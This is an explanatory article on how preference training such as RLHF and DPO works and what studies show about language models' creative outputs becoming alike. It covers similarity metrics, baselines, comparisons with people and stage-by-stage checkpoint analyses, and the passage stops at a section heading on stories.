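# Preference training without ground truth and the homogenization of creative output

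## What is preference training, and what does it mean to have no ground truth?

Preference training is a stage in building AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect judgments comparing two or more responses to the same request, then adjust the model to write more like the preferred ones. The method spread because people can often recognise a clear explanation or a good joke without being able to define one. Researchers have since asked whether it makes models' writing less varied, and whether people who write with these models produce more similar work.

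In machine learning, "ground truth" means the known right answer against which a developer scores a response. An arithmetic problem has one, but a request such as "write a story" does not. A response to that request can fail, for example by breaking off halfway or by being a recipe, but among the many stories that don't fail, only readers' judgment can pick out the right one. Preference training uses readers' choices in place of ground truth.

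### From base model to assistant

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It works through a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on everything before it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes the probability of a whole text *x* with *T* tokens as the product of these steps:

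$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

To produce a text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this process, called sampling, the same request can produce two different stories. Users and developers can raise the "temperature", which flattens the probabilities so that unlikely tokens turn up more often, or use a "top-p" setting, which cuts off the least likely ones. Variety therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, which may spread the probability over thousands of different stories or concentrate it almost entirely on a handful.

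Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with more questions about capitals, in Lambert's example, because lists of questions are common on the web. Everything developers do to the model after this is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but it applies only to the tokens of the response. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose training recipe became the template for the field, used roughly 10,000 such examples. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris, and it writes a story when asked for one.

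### Two poems about a goldfish

SFT shows the model what a response looks like but doesn't compare better responses with worse ones. Lambert illustrates that comparison with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he requested from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o in February 2025. One is written in tidy rhymed couplets about a fish whose heart is bigger than its bowl. The other plays on the old belief that goldfish remember only three seconds, so every lap of the bowl is new. Lambert asks which poem is better but doesn't answer.

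In preference training, a rater sees two texts, such as two poems, and has to pick one, sometimes marking whether the preference is strong or slight. The developer stores the pair as "chosen" and "rejected". As Lambert points out, the rater only has to prefer the chosen text to the other one. It may still be bad or, where correctness applies, incorrect.

The next step turns many such choices into a reward model, which gives any response a single score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If poem A has score $r_A$ and poem B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

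$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give A a 69 percent chance, and so do scores of 101.2 and 100.4. Equal scores give 50 percent. Fitting the reward model means making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. With a difference of 0.8, the loss is about 0.37 if the rater picked the higher-scoring poem and about 1.17 if the rater picked the other, so choices the model gave a low probability change the scores most.

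The rule assumes that one number per text is enough, which matters a good deal for poems. The formula treats a figure of 69 percent the same way whether all readers lean slightly toward the couplets or 69 in 100 love them and 31 can't stand them.

In the last step the model writes fresh responses to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective is

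$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a request from the training set *D*, *y* is a response, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, built on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

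$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to texts that the reference model considered unlikely. The number β sets the penalty's strength. A larger β keeps the new model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase the reward. Developers use the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like, and too much optimization against it produces text that scores well but reads badly.

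The objective does not directly reward variety. The reward term alone would be highest for a model that always returned its top-scoring goldfish poem. Only the penalty prevents this. The exact solution to the trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It defines a text's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for that text to the reference model's, and puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then raises the probability of the chosen poem relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference model, without the model having to write new poems.

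Since InstructGPT, developers have moved to many rounds of post-training, and they often use preference judgments made by a model. Lambert reports that a strong language model rates the responses in most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods. Much of the newer training uses no preferences, but this is possible only where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

### Three kinds of task

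The easiest tasks to train on have a checkable answer. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when one can measure its correctness objectively against a definitive ground truth. For example, a program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run a piece of code. The program's result then replaces the reward model's score. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

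Other tasks have a right answer that is hard to check. *Golden Goose* (2026) gives the examples of theorem proving and medical diagnostic reasoning, whose solutions are too long for simple automatic checks, and reports that people who assemble training problems typically discard such tasks. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), even a maths problem with a known solution can be hard to check if it takes reasoning to see that two expressions are equivalent. The difficulty also depends on the tools available. A proof in ordinary prose needs an expert reader, but a computer can check the same proof line by line once somebody has put it into a formal language.

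Other tasks have no such answer, either because several responses are equally good or because readers differ in taste. A café owner who wants a slogan could be equally happy with any of twenty. With the goldfish poems, one reader may enjoy the couplets that another finds cloying. A reward model should give the slogans equal scores, but for the poems it needs some record of how readers disagree.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly classifies tasks by the information that determines the answer. In a "fully verifiable" task, the request alone is enough. An "ideally verifiable" task also needs some further context, which then serves as a certificate for checking the answer. "Unverifiable" tasks are distinguished by subjective disagreement. A diagnosis and a poem are both hard to grade, but they are different problems under this scheme because a missing test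 result may settle the diagnosis, while no further fact about the goldfish will settle how good the poem is.

Real tasks mix qualities that can be checked with matters of taste. A story has checkable parts, such as its length or language. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, and screened out responses with objective faults before asking people for their preferences. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gathered 317 million real-world judgments on 2.8 million texts, including upvotes on stories, paper acceptances and merged code. It split preferences into a part that a program can check, a part that can be put into words for a judge, a part that people share but is hard to put into words, and a remainder of personal taste and noise. Mathematics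 also involves some taste. On a maths question-and-answer site, programs that tested correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, and written criteria such as "airtight steps" predicted this better.

People can agree in their preferences even without ground truth. For stories on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, Spangher and colleagues trained a model directly on texts and upvotes and measured how often it ranked a well-liked story above a less liked one. Guessing would give 0.5. The model reached 0.79, which fell toward 0.73 as the researchers removed irrelevant cues. A set of 144 written or programmed criteria reached only 0.665. So crowds do share some taste in fiction, and the rubrics that people can write down miss a good part of it. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, only that the other explanations they tested do not account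 for it. Upvotes are also not a ground truth about quality, because they record only what one community rewarded.

### How common are requests with many good answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 37,426 short, non-toxic English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4o to sort the requests by whether they had one valid response or several. It found 8,817 closed-ended requests, such as how many atoms there are in 6.71 grams of sulfur, and 26,070 open-ended ones, which form the dataset Infinity-Chat. About three quarters of the sorted requests therefore had no single answer.

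The team also sorted the open-ended requests into a taxonomy of six groups and 17 finer categories. A request can have several labels, so the categories' shares add up to well over 100 percent.

| Group | Categories and their share of open-ended requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creative content | creative content generation 58.0% | a short poem about watching a sunset |
| Alternative styles | writing genres 38.5%, communication styles 3.2% | a play script in the style of Dilbert |
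| Information-seeking | concept explanations 23.6%, skill development 23.5%, problem solving 19.3%, recommendations 11.0%, personal advice 4.1%, decision support 2.2% | a three-day plan for Osaka |
| Open-ended questions | analytical 22.6%, speculative 22.2%, abstract 10.0%, philosophical 3.5%, ambiguous everyday 2.6% | whether honey is magical |
| Brainstorming | brainstorming and ideation 15.2% | a smartwatch feature for older people |
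| Alternative perspectives | controversial 2.5%, value-laden 2.3% | whether free speech involves a paradox |

Human raters mostly agreed with the sorting. Jiang and colleagues showed 100 of the open-ended requests to three people each, and for 89 of them the majority agreed that several answers would be acceptable. Raters estimated that there were more than 20 reasonable answers in about 35 percent of the individual ratings, and fewer than three in 19 percent. They often disagreed about the same request, so whether a request is open-ended is partly a matter of judgment.

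"Open-ended" is a broader category than "a matter of taste", however. One request in the set asks for a sentence whose last word is "apple", which has endless good answers, but a program could check every one of them. Others ask how to build an online forum, and some answers to that won't work. The share of requests for creative content better indicates how often the answer is a matter of taste. These made up 58 percent of the open-ended requests, or roughly 43 percent of all the requests GPT-4o sorted. That figure covers only short English messages to one family of models, but it does show that stories, poems and jokes are an ordinary use of chatbots.

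### Three levels of sameness

Complaints that AI writing "all sounds the same" run together three different claims, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

One claim is that a single model repeats itself. A model asked for fifty goldfish poems may tell the same story in forty of them. This is usually called mode collapse, which means that a model returns a few similar outputs where many good ones exist. It is a property of a single model's probability distribution, which preference training adjusts.

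Another claim is that different models converge. Jiang and colleagues call this inter-model homogeneity, though they also extend the term "mode collapse" to cover it. The goldfish poems, which came from rival companies' models, are a small example. Both are titled "The Optimistic Goldfish" and call the fish "bright and bold" within the first two lines. A single pair is weak evidence, though, and the request nearly dictates the title. Models can also converge without repeating themselves, since two models might each write a wide range of poems and still cover the same range. Preference training may not be the cause of convergence. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and models that learn from other models' output as possible explanations, but they don't settle the question.

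The last claim is that people who write with these models come to write alike. Homogenization means that texts from different writers or models become more similar, so the term covers both this case and convergence between models. People choose what to ask for and edit or discard what comes back, so a repetitive model need not make its users repetitive. But each user might also find the model's suggestion fresh, having never seen the thousands of near-copies that other users received. Jiang and colleagues raise the effect on human writing as a long-term worry, but they measured sameness only in models. Testing for this effect requires comparing people who write with a model to people who write without one.

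## How alike are the outputs of current models, and compared with what?

Researchers test whether a model repeats itself, or whether several models converge, by sending the same request many times and measuring how much the responses vary. The result depends on which features they measure, because fifty poems can use different words and still tell the same story. It also depends on what they compare the responses with, since any two poems about a goldfish will have something in common, whoever wrote them.

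### Ways to measure variety

The simplest measures count words. *Distinct-n* is the number of different sequences of *n* words in a set of texts, divided by the total number of such sequences. A score near 1 means that the texts almost never reuse a phrase. A program can calculate this instantly but can't recognise a paraphrase, so word variety can rise while variety of meaning falls. Here are two invented sets of metaphors:

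| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Time is a river. Time is a thief. Time is a candle. | Time is a river. Hours flow downstream. Every moment drifts seaward. |
| Different words / all words | 6 / 12 = 0.5 | 11 / 11 = 1.0 |
| Different ideas | 3 | 1 |

Set B has twice the word variety of set A, yet all three of its sentences compare time to flowing water. Set B also has more varied pairs of neighbouring words, with 8 different pairs out of 8, compared with 5 out of 9 in set A.

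Embedding similarity is an attempt to measure meaning instead. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. For a set of responses, researchers average the similarity over all pairs (1,225 pairs for 50 responses). Some papers report the distance, which is one minus the similarity. A similarity of 0.8 does not mean that two texts share 80 percent of their content, and different embedding models can give the same pair different scores.

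The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different texts. It starts from a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* texts, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1, and the score is about 1.4. The score would be 1 if the texts were identical and 2 if they were unrelated. For fifty texts in which every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the score is only about 3.5.

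Embeddings can miss differences that matter to a reader. "You should quit your job" and "You should not quit your job" differ by one word and are about the same subject, so an embedding model may place them close together. To catch this, researchers can use a model trained to classify whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and then count the contradictory pairs. This works for advice and opinions but is less useful for poems, because a poem that describes time as a river doesn't contradict one that describes it as a thief.

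The most direct approach is to label the main idea of each response and look at how the responses are spread over the ideas. If idea *i* has a share $p_i$ of the responses, the effective number of ideas is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.64 and the effective number is about 1.9, because the two rare ideas add little variety. The weakness of this measure is that somebody has to decide what counts as the same idea, such as whether a river and a tide are one idea or two.

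Very different sets of texts can have the same average similarity. Suppose that two texts with the same idea have a similarity of 0.85 and two texts with different ideas have a similarity of 0.70. If 80 percent of the texts in a set share one idea and two other ideas account for 10 percent each, two texts drawn at random have the same idea 66 percent of the time, so the average similarity is about 0.80. Fifty looser paraphrases of a single idea could also average 0.80. A reader who wanted something other than the common idea would find it only in the first set.

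### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues also tested more than 70 models on 100 of their open-ended requests, and they report 25 of the models in detail. They collected 50 responses to each request from every model, using a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For each model and request, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of responses. The average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

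Models' answers were not much more varied when requests left more room for variety. Jiang and colleagues compared requests that at least one of three raters estimated had more than 20 reasonable answers with the rest. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.800 for these requests and 0.837 for the others.

Responses from different models were also close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 with a version of Alibaba's Qwen and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models returned the same complete motto for a page about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Because both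 models come from Alibaba, this match is little evidence of similarity between rival companies' models.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to a request and picked out the 50 most similar ones. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, though they should all have come from one if each model had its own distinctive way of answering.

### The baseline problem

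Whether 0.8 is high depends on how other pairs of texts score. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues paired responses at random from their whole pool, so the two usually answered different requests. These pairs all scored between 0.1 and 0.2, far below pairs of responses to the same request.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that almost any answers to the same request would be more alike than this baseline, which pairs answers to unrelated requests. One pair might match a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two competent answers to the same request share a subject, a language and often a length, whether or not models are converging. Scoring above the baseline therefore shows only that the models stay on topic.

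A better baseline, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is the similarity of two responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They estimated it from Jiang and colleagues' own data, using responses from 43 models that the team had shared with them. In one version, a clustering program grouped the embedded responses to each of 50 requests, and the researchers compared responses from different groups. In the other, Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses to each of 15 requests and assigned each to a core idea, without seeing the embeddings. The two methods gave similar results:

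| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered) | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | – | 81% | 61.2% |

Most pairs of responses with different ideas have a similarity above 0.7, and between a fifth and a third are above 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses express the same idea. High similarity between different ideas also lowers the Vendi score. If fifty responses all expressed different ideas but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, the score would be only about 5.8.

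The models do often return to the same ideas, though the effect is smaller than a comparison with 0.11 suggests. Same-request pairs overall exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The figures in the last row come from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figures under ordinary sampling were at least as high.

The stricter baseline has its own weaknesses. The clustering method groups responses by their embeddings, then uses the same embeddings to measure how far apart they are. Both methods also use only text written by models. If all models share a house style, that style makes their metaphors more similar, whether about rivers or thieves, and a comparison with the baseline understates how alike the models are. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no effect of style across different requests, where pairs from one model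 averaged 0.111 and pairs from different models averaged 0.109. They could not rule out an effect among answers to the same request. Settling that question would require a comparison with human writers.

The finding that eight models contributed to the 50 most similar responses also lacks a baseline, because nobody knows what 25 human writers with 50 attempts each would score. Jiang and colleagues explain that the count would be one if the models were completely distinctive. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that 50 responses would come from about 22 of the 25 models if a response carried no trace of the model that wrote it. Eight is closer to the count for completely distinctive models, at least on this scale.

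Embeddings also may not measure variety reliably. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant checked automatic measures of diversity against human ratings. Embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content, but it did worse than human raters. It did worse still on texts chosen so that variety in wording gave no clue to variety in content. Nobody has repeated that check on a large scale with current embedding models and the kinds of requests people send to chatbots.

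### How many metaphors for time?

In the best-known illustration of the Hivemind effect, Jiang and colleagues plotted metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models, as dots on a plane. The dots formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". To plot the texts this way, a program has to reduce each text's long embedding to two numbers, using the two directions in which the texts differ most.

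Reducing the embeddings to two directions discards much of the variation. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on time and eleven other topics, such as love, food and the internet. The two directions captured between 25 and 41 percent of the variance, and it took 60 to 110 directions to capture 90 percent. Three clustering methods applied to fuller embeddings all found more than two groups for every topic, but their counts varied widely. One method might find six groups and another forty for the same topic, which is a reason not to treat any count as the number of ideas.

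The labels are easier to interpret. Claude Fable 5 read the 750 metaphors about time and labeled each by what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, followed by a sculptor (18.4 percent), a pickpocket (16.4 percent) and a weaver (13.6 percent). There were also many rarer comparisons, including fire, currency, glaciers and candles. The shares total more than 100 percent because 132 responses offered several metaphors. With every comparison counted separately, the effective number was 6.2.

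Responses that offered a choice of metaphors raised that number considerably, and most of them came from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor for time, the river's share rose to 85.1 percent and the effective number fell to 1.86. The two-cluster picture was therefore wrong, and it understated the concentration on this topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in the original study's data from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent of those responses, thieves in 4.5 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. All 43 models have weights that anyone can download, and they are not the same set as the 25 in the picture, so weaving may have been more common among those 25.

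Time was also an unusually strong example, ranking among the least varied of the twelve topics on most of the measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the responses that the labelling model could classify, and the average effective number of ideas was 3.3. That is still low for 750 responses per topic, but the model could not classify about a fifth of the responses, and some of those may have been the most unusual.

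It is also unclear how much of the river metaphor's popularity comes from the models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so we would expect a model that learned from human writing to do so often. When the Allen School (2026), the computer science school at the University of Washington, announced the Hivemind study's best paper award at the NeurIPS conference, it suggested that ten people might write ten unique metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had not asked any people to write one for the study. Schaeffer and colleagues did ask people, in a small pilot with online workers, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

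### What the Hivemind paper now claims

Jiang and colleagues published a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026, a few weeks after the critique. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the caption of the time figure as saying that the responses "form just two primary clusters". The current caption refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which describes the picture, not the number of ideas. The main text now uses the phrase "two primary visual clusters".

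The revised paper is also more careful about the baseline, describing the random pairs as a reference for the similarity scale and "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". The critics quote a conclusion that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", but the current version calls training one component of a broader approach. It lists as limitations that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation and that the split between rivers and weavers may oversimplify.

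The paper still reports an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases and still describes the effect as "pronounced". Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the measurement. They tested mostly newer models on a different set of requests and found an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model. But they dispute that this similarity shows a collapse of ideas, and neither team has the human responses needed to show how unusual it is.

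### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, gave three standard psychological tests of creativity to 22 language models and 102 people. In the Alternative Uses Task, respondents list as many creative uses as possible for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

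Wenger and Kenett preferred tests that ask for lists of uses or words to stories, because such lists have little style. Models might write stories with different plots but the same sentence rhythms, and comparing embeddings could make the stories' content seem more alike than it is. The main comparison used seven models from seven developers to avoid counting closely related models as independent.

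*We're Different, We're the Same*, the study's 2025 preprint, gives the detailed results. The researchers combined all of a participant's answers to one prompt into a single text, embedded it and measured its distance from the text of every other participant in the same group. Higher numbers in the variety columns mean that members of the group differed more from one another. The originality score measures how far a single participant's answers lie from the prompt or from each other.

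| Task | Variety among people | Variety among models | Originality of people | Originality of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.738 | 0.459 | 0.696 | 0.711 |
| Forward Flow | 0.835 | 0.534 | 0.637 | 0.603 |
| Divergent Association | 0.819 | 0.665 | 0.753 | 0.801 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, slightly ahead on two tasks and behind on the third. But as a group, the models were much more alike than the people, with differences in variety of 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. Psychologists usually consider a difference of 0.8 large.

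The size of the gap is more informative than its very small p-values. Seven models make only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent observations.

Wenger and Kenett checked several other explanations. Their first wording of the Alternative Uses prompt led models to write longer answers than people, which might have made the models' answers look more alike, so they reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched. They then repeated the comparison using only one-word answers. Variety was 0.850 among people and 0.708 among models, a gap of 0.142, about half the original 0.279. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the form of the answers, although one-word answers also leave out some more elaborate ideas.

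The online participants may have used chatbots themselves, which would have made the human group look less varied and the gap smaller. To check, the researchers analysed human answers that others had collected in person before chatbots were common. Variety in the older data was slightly higher on the Alternative Uses Task and slightly lower on the other two tasks, so the human baseline does not seem to depend on who was recruited online.

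Using models from different companies added little variety. On a longer list of objects, five versions of Meta's Llama had an average variety of 0.441, while the seven models from separate developers had 0.445, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the models to be bold and original and promising $200 for the highest score raised their variety on the Alternative Uses Task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

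These results support the claim that a group of chatbots gives a narrower range of answers than a group of people on short verbal tasks. They don't show that the same is true of poems or novels, or that preference training is the cause. The researchers tested only commercially available models that had already been trained to follow conversational and safety guidelines, and they note that models without this training might behave differently (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*).

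### The same requests for people and models

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) addresses the baseline problem more directly by comparing people and models on the same open-ended prompts in 13 languages. Responses from a single model were more alike than responses from different people, with an average similarity of 0.857 compared with 0.657. The human figure still supports Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, because people's responses to the same prompt are also far more alike than texts on unrelated subjects.

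The researchers deliberately compared one model with many people. They argue that most people hear from many other humans but consult the same model, so the model's range matters to everyone who relies on it. The comparison supports a conclusion about what happens if one model replaces a crowd, but it does not show that a model repeats itself more than a person would. One person who had to write fifty metaphors about time might also come back to rivers. Testing that would require repeated answers from the same individuals.

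A fairer test of convergence between models compares one answer from each of two models with one answer from each of two people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and the average gap in similarity was 0.093, less than half the gap between one model and many people. The exception was Basque, where the human answers were more alike and the difference was statistically significant.

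Other comparisons with people have mixed results, partly because they measure different things. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 24 people and 24 models on inventing words and metaphors. The models scored higher on every criterion. The paper judged homogeneity by how much the participants' uniqueness scores varied, and by this measure the human group was only slightly less homogeneous. Two people can get the same score for completely different metaphors, so the small difference doesn't contradict the larger ones that Wenger and Kenett found in the content of answers.

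*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared how people and models rated emotions on a scale from 1 to 6, rather than how they wrote. It calculated the effective number of scale points each group used, with the same entropy formula that gives the effective number of ideas. People used more of the scale than models did, for every category of emotion and every cultural background the models had to adopt. The models' answers were narrower even though they could choose only among six numbers and style could play no part. Because the study measured emotion ratings, it doesn't directly show how alike models' stories are.

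### Are newer models more alike?

Most of these studies describe models at one moment. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman, Wenger and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend across models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They tested 69 models from 12 providers. Some requests failed, which left usable answers from 68 models on the Alternative Uses Task and from 67 on Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended requests.

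The researchers divided the months in which models had appeared into nine consecutive periods. Within each period, they measured the distance between different providers' answers to the same request. They fitted a straight line to see whether this distance changed across periods. Because some providers release many more models than others, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per provider in each period.

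The distance fell in all 1,000 repetitions, on both sets of requests. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with most of the drop since 2025. The convergence is therefore substantial on a test that asks for unusual uses of objects, but very slight on the kinds of request that people send to chatbots.

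The study has no human participants, but Wenger and Kenett's results offer a rough comparison. They used the same embedding model and combined answers on the Alternative Uses Task in the same way, and people's answers had an average distance of 0.738. The newest models are below 0.40 and seem to be further from the human level than the 2023 models were. The two studies used different objects and prompt wording, so the exact size of the gap isn't reliable.

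Length could explain part of the trend. Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as one text, and newer models may write longer lists, which tend to overlap more. In Wenger and Kenett's experiment, the prompt that led to longer answers reduced the models' variety from 0.459 to 0.427. Patel and colleagues list limiting response length among the checks still to be done. They also collected only one answer per model for each request, which is enough to compare models with one another but not to show whether each model has become more repetitive.

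The fitted line describes an association with release date. Between 2023 and 2026, developers changed their training data, model designs and post-training, and some trained new models on the output of existing ones. Any of these changes could have made the answers more alike.

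## At which stage of training is variety lost?

To find out which stage of training narrows a model's writing, researchers need to test the same model before and after each stage. Few studies have done this because most companies release only the finished model. The early ones suggested that RLHF was responsible, but a larger study from 2026 found that most of the variety was lost earlier, during SFT.

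### The early case against RLHF

In the best-known early study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models after SFT with models after RLHF on summarising and following instructions. RLHF improved the responses but made a model's responses to the same request much more alike. On some measures, responses to different requests also became more similar.

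Other researchers concluded that SFT does not reduce variety. In slides for *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell cited Kirk and wrote that the loss of variety "does not occur for SFT models". They illustrated the loss with a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. All three responses they showed begin with "Dr. Amelia" and give her an elderly or ailing relative. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) still say that SFT maintains variety and RLHF reduces it.

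But Kirk's comparison started from the SFT model. It shows that RLHF narrows a model further, but does not measure how much of the base model's range SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured each step in turn and reported that SFT and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety. One is the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, and the other is the variety of the finished texts.

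### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) included the base model in their comparison, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints of the same size: the base model and 12 models trained from it along three separate paths.

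The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The line then went through DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and used only reinforcement learning on the base model, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

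Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, including summaries, maths problems, programming, questions about contested values and stories. They collected 16 responses to each prompt and deleted any written-out reasoning, so that they compared only the final answers. Their four measures were word variety, embedding distance, contradiction between responses and the Vendi score. This table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks:

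| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both lines that used it. Because the lines used the same methods but different data, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrow set of examples from two models explains the steep early drop in Think. They add that DPO seems to do so little there because the model's responses are already alike, so the chosen and rejected texts in a pair differ too little for DPO to learn much from them.

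However, comparing the two lines doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the developers started Instruct from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. They then trained it again on the broader examples, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. The broader examples may be the reason, but a second round of training on other data might have had some of the same effect. Settling this would require training the base model twice, changing only the examples.

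Preference training could still be an indirect cause of the large loss of variety during SFT. Models such as GPT-4 wrote many of the SFT examples, and their developers had already trained them on human preferences. A model that learns to imitate them can pick up their narrow range without being trained on any preference pairs. SFT might remove much less variety if thousands of different people wrote the examples.

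### What happened to stories

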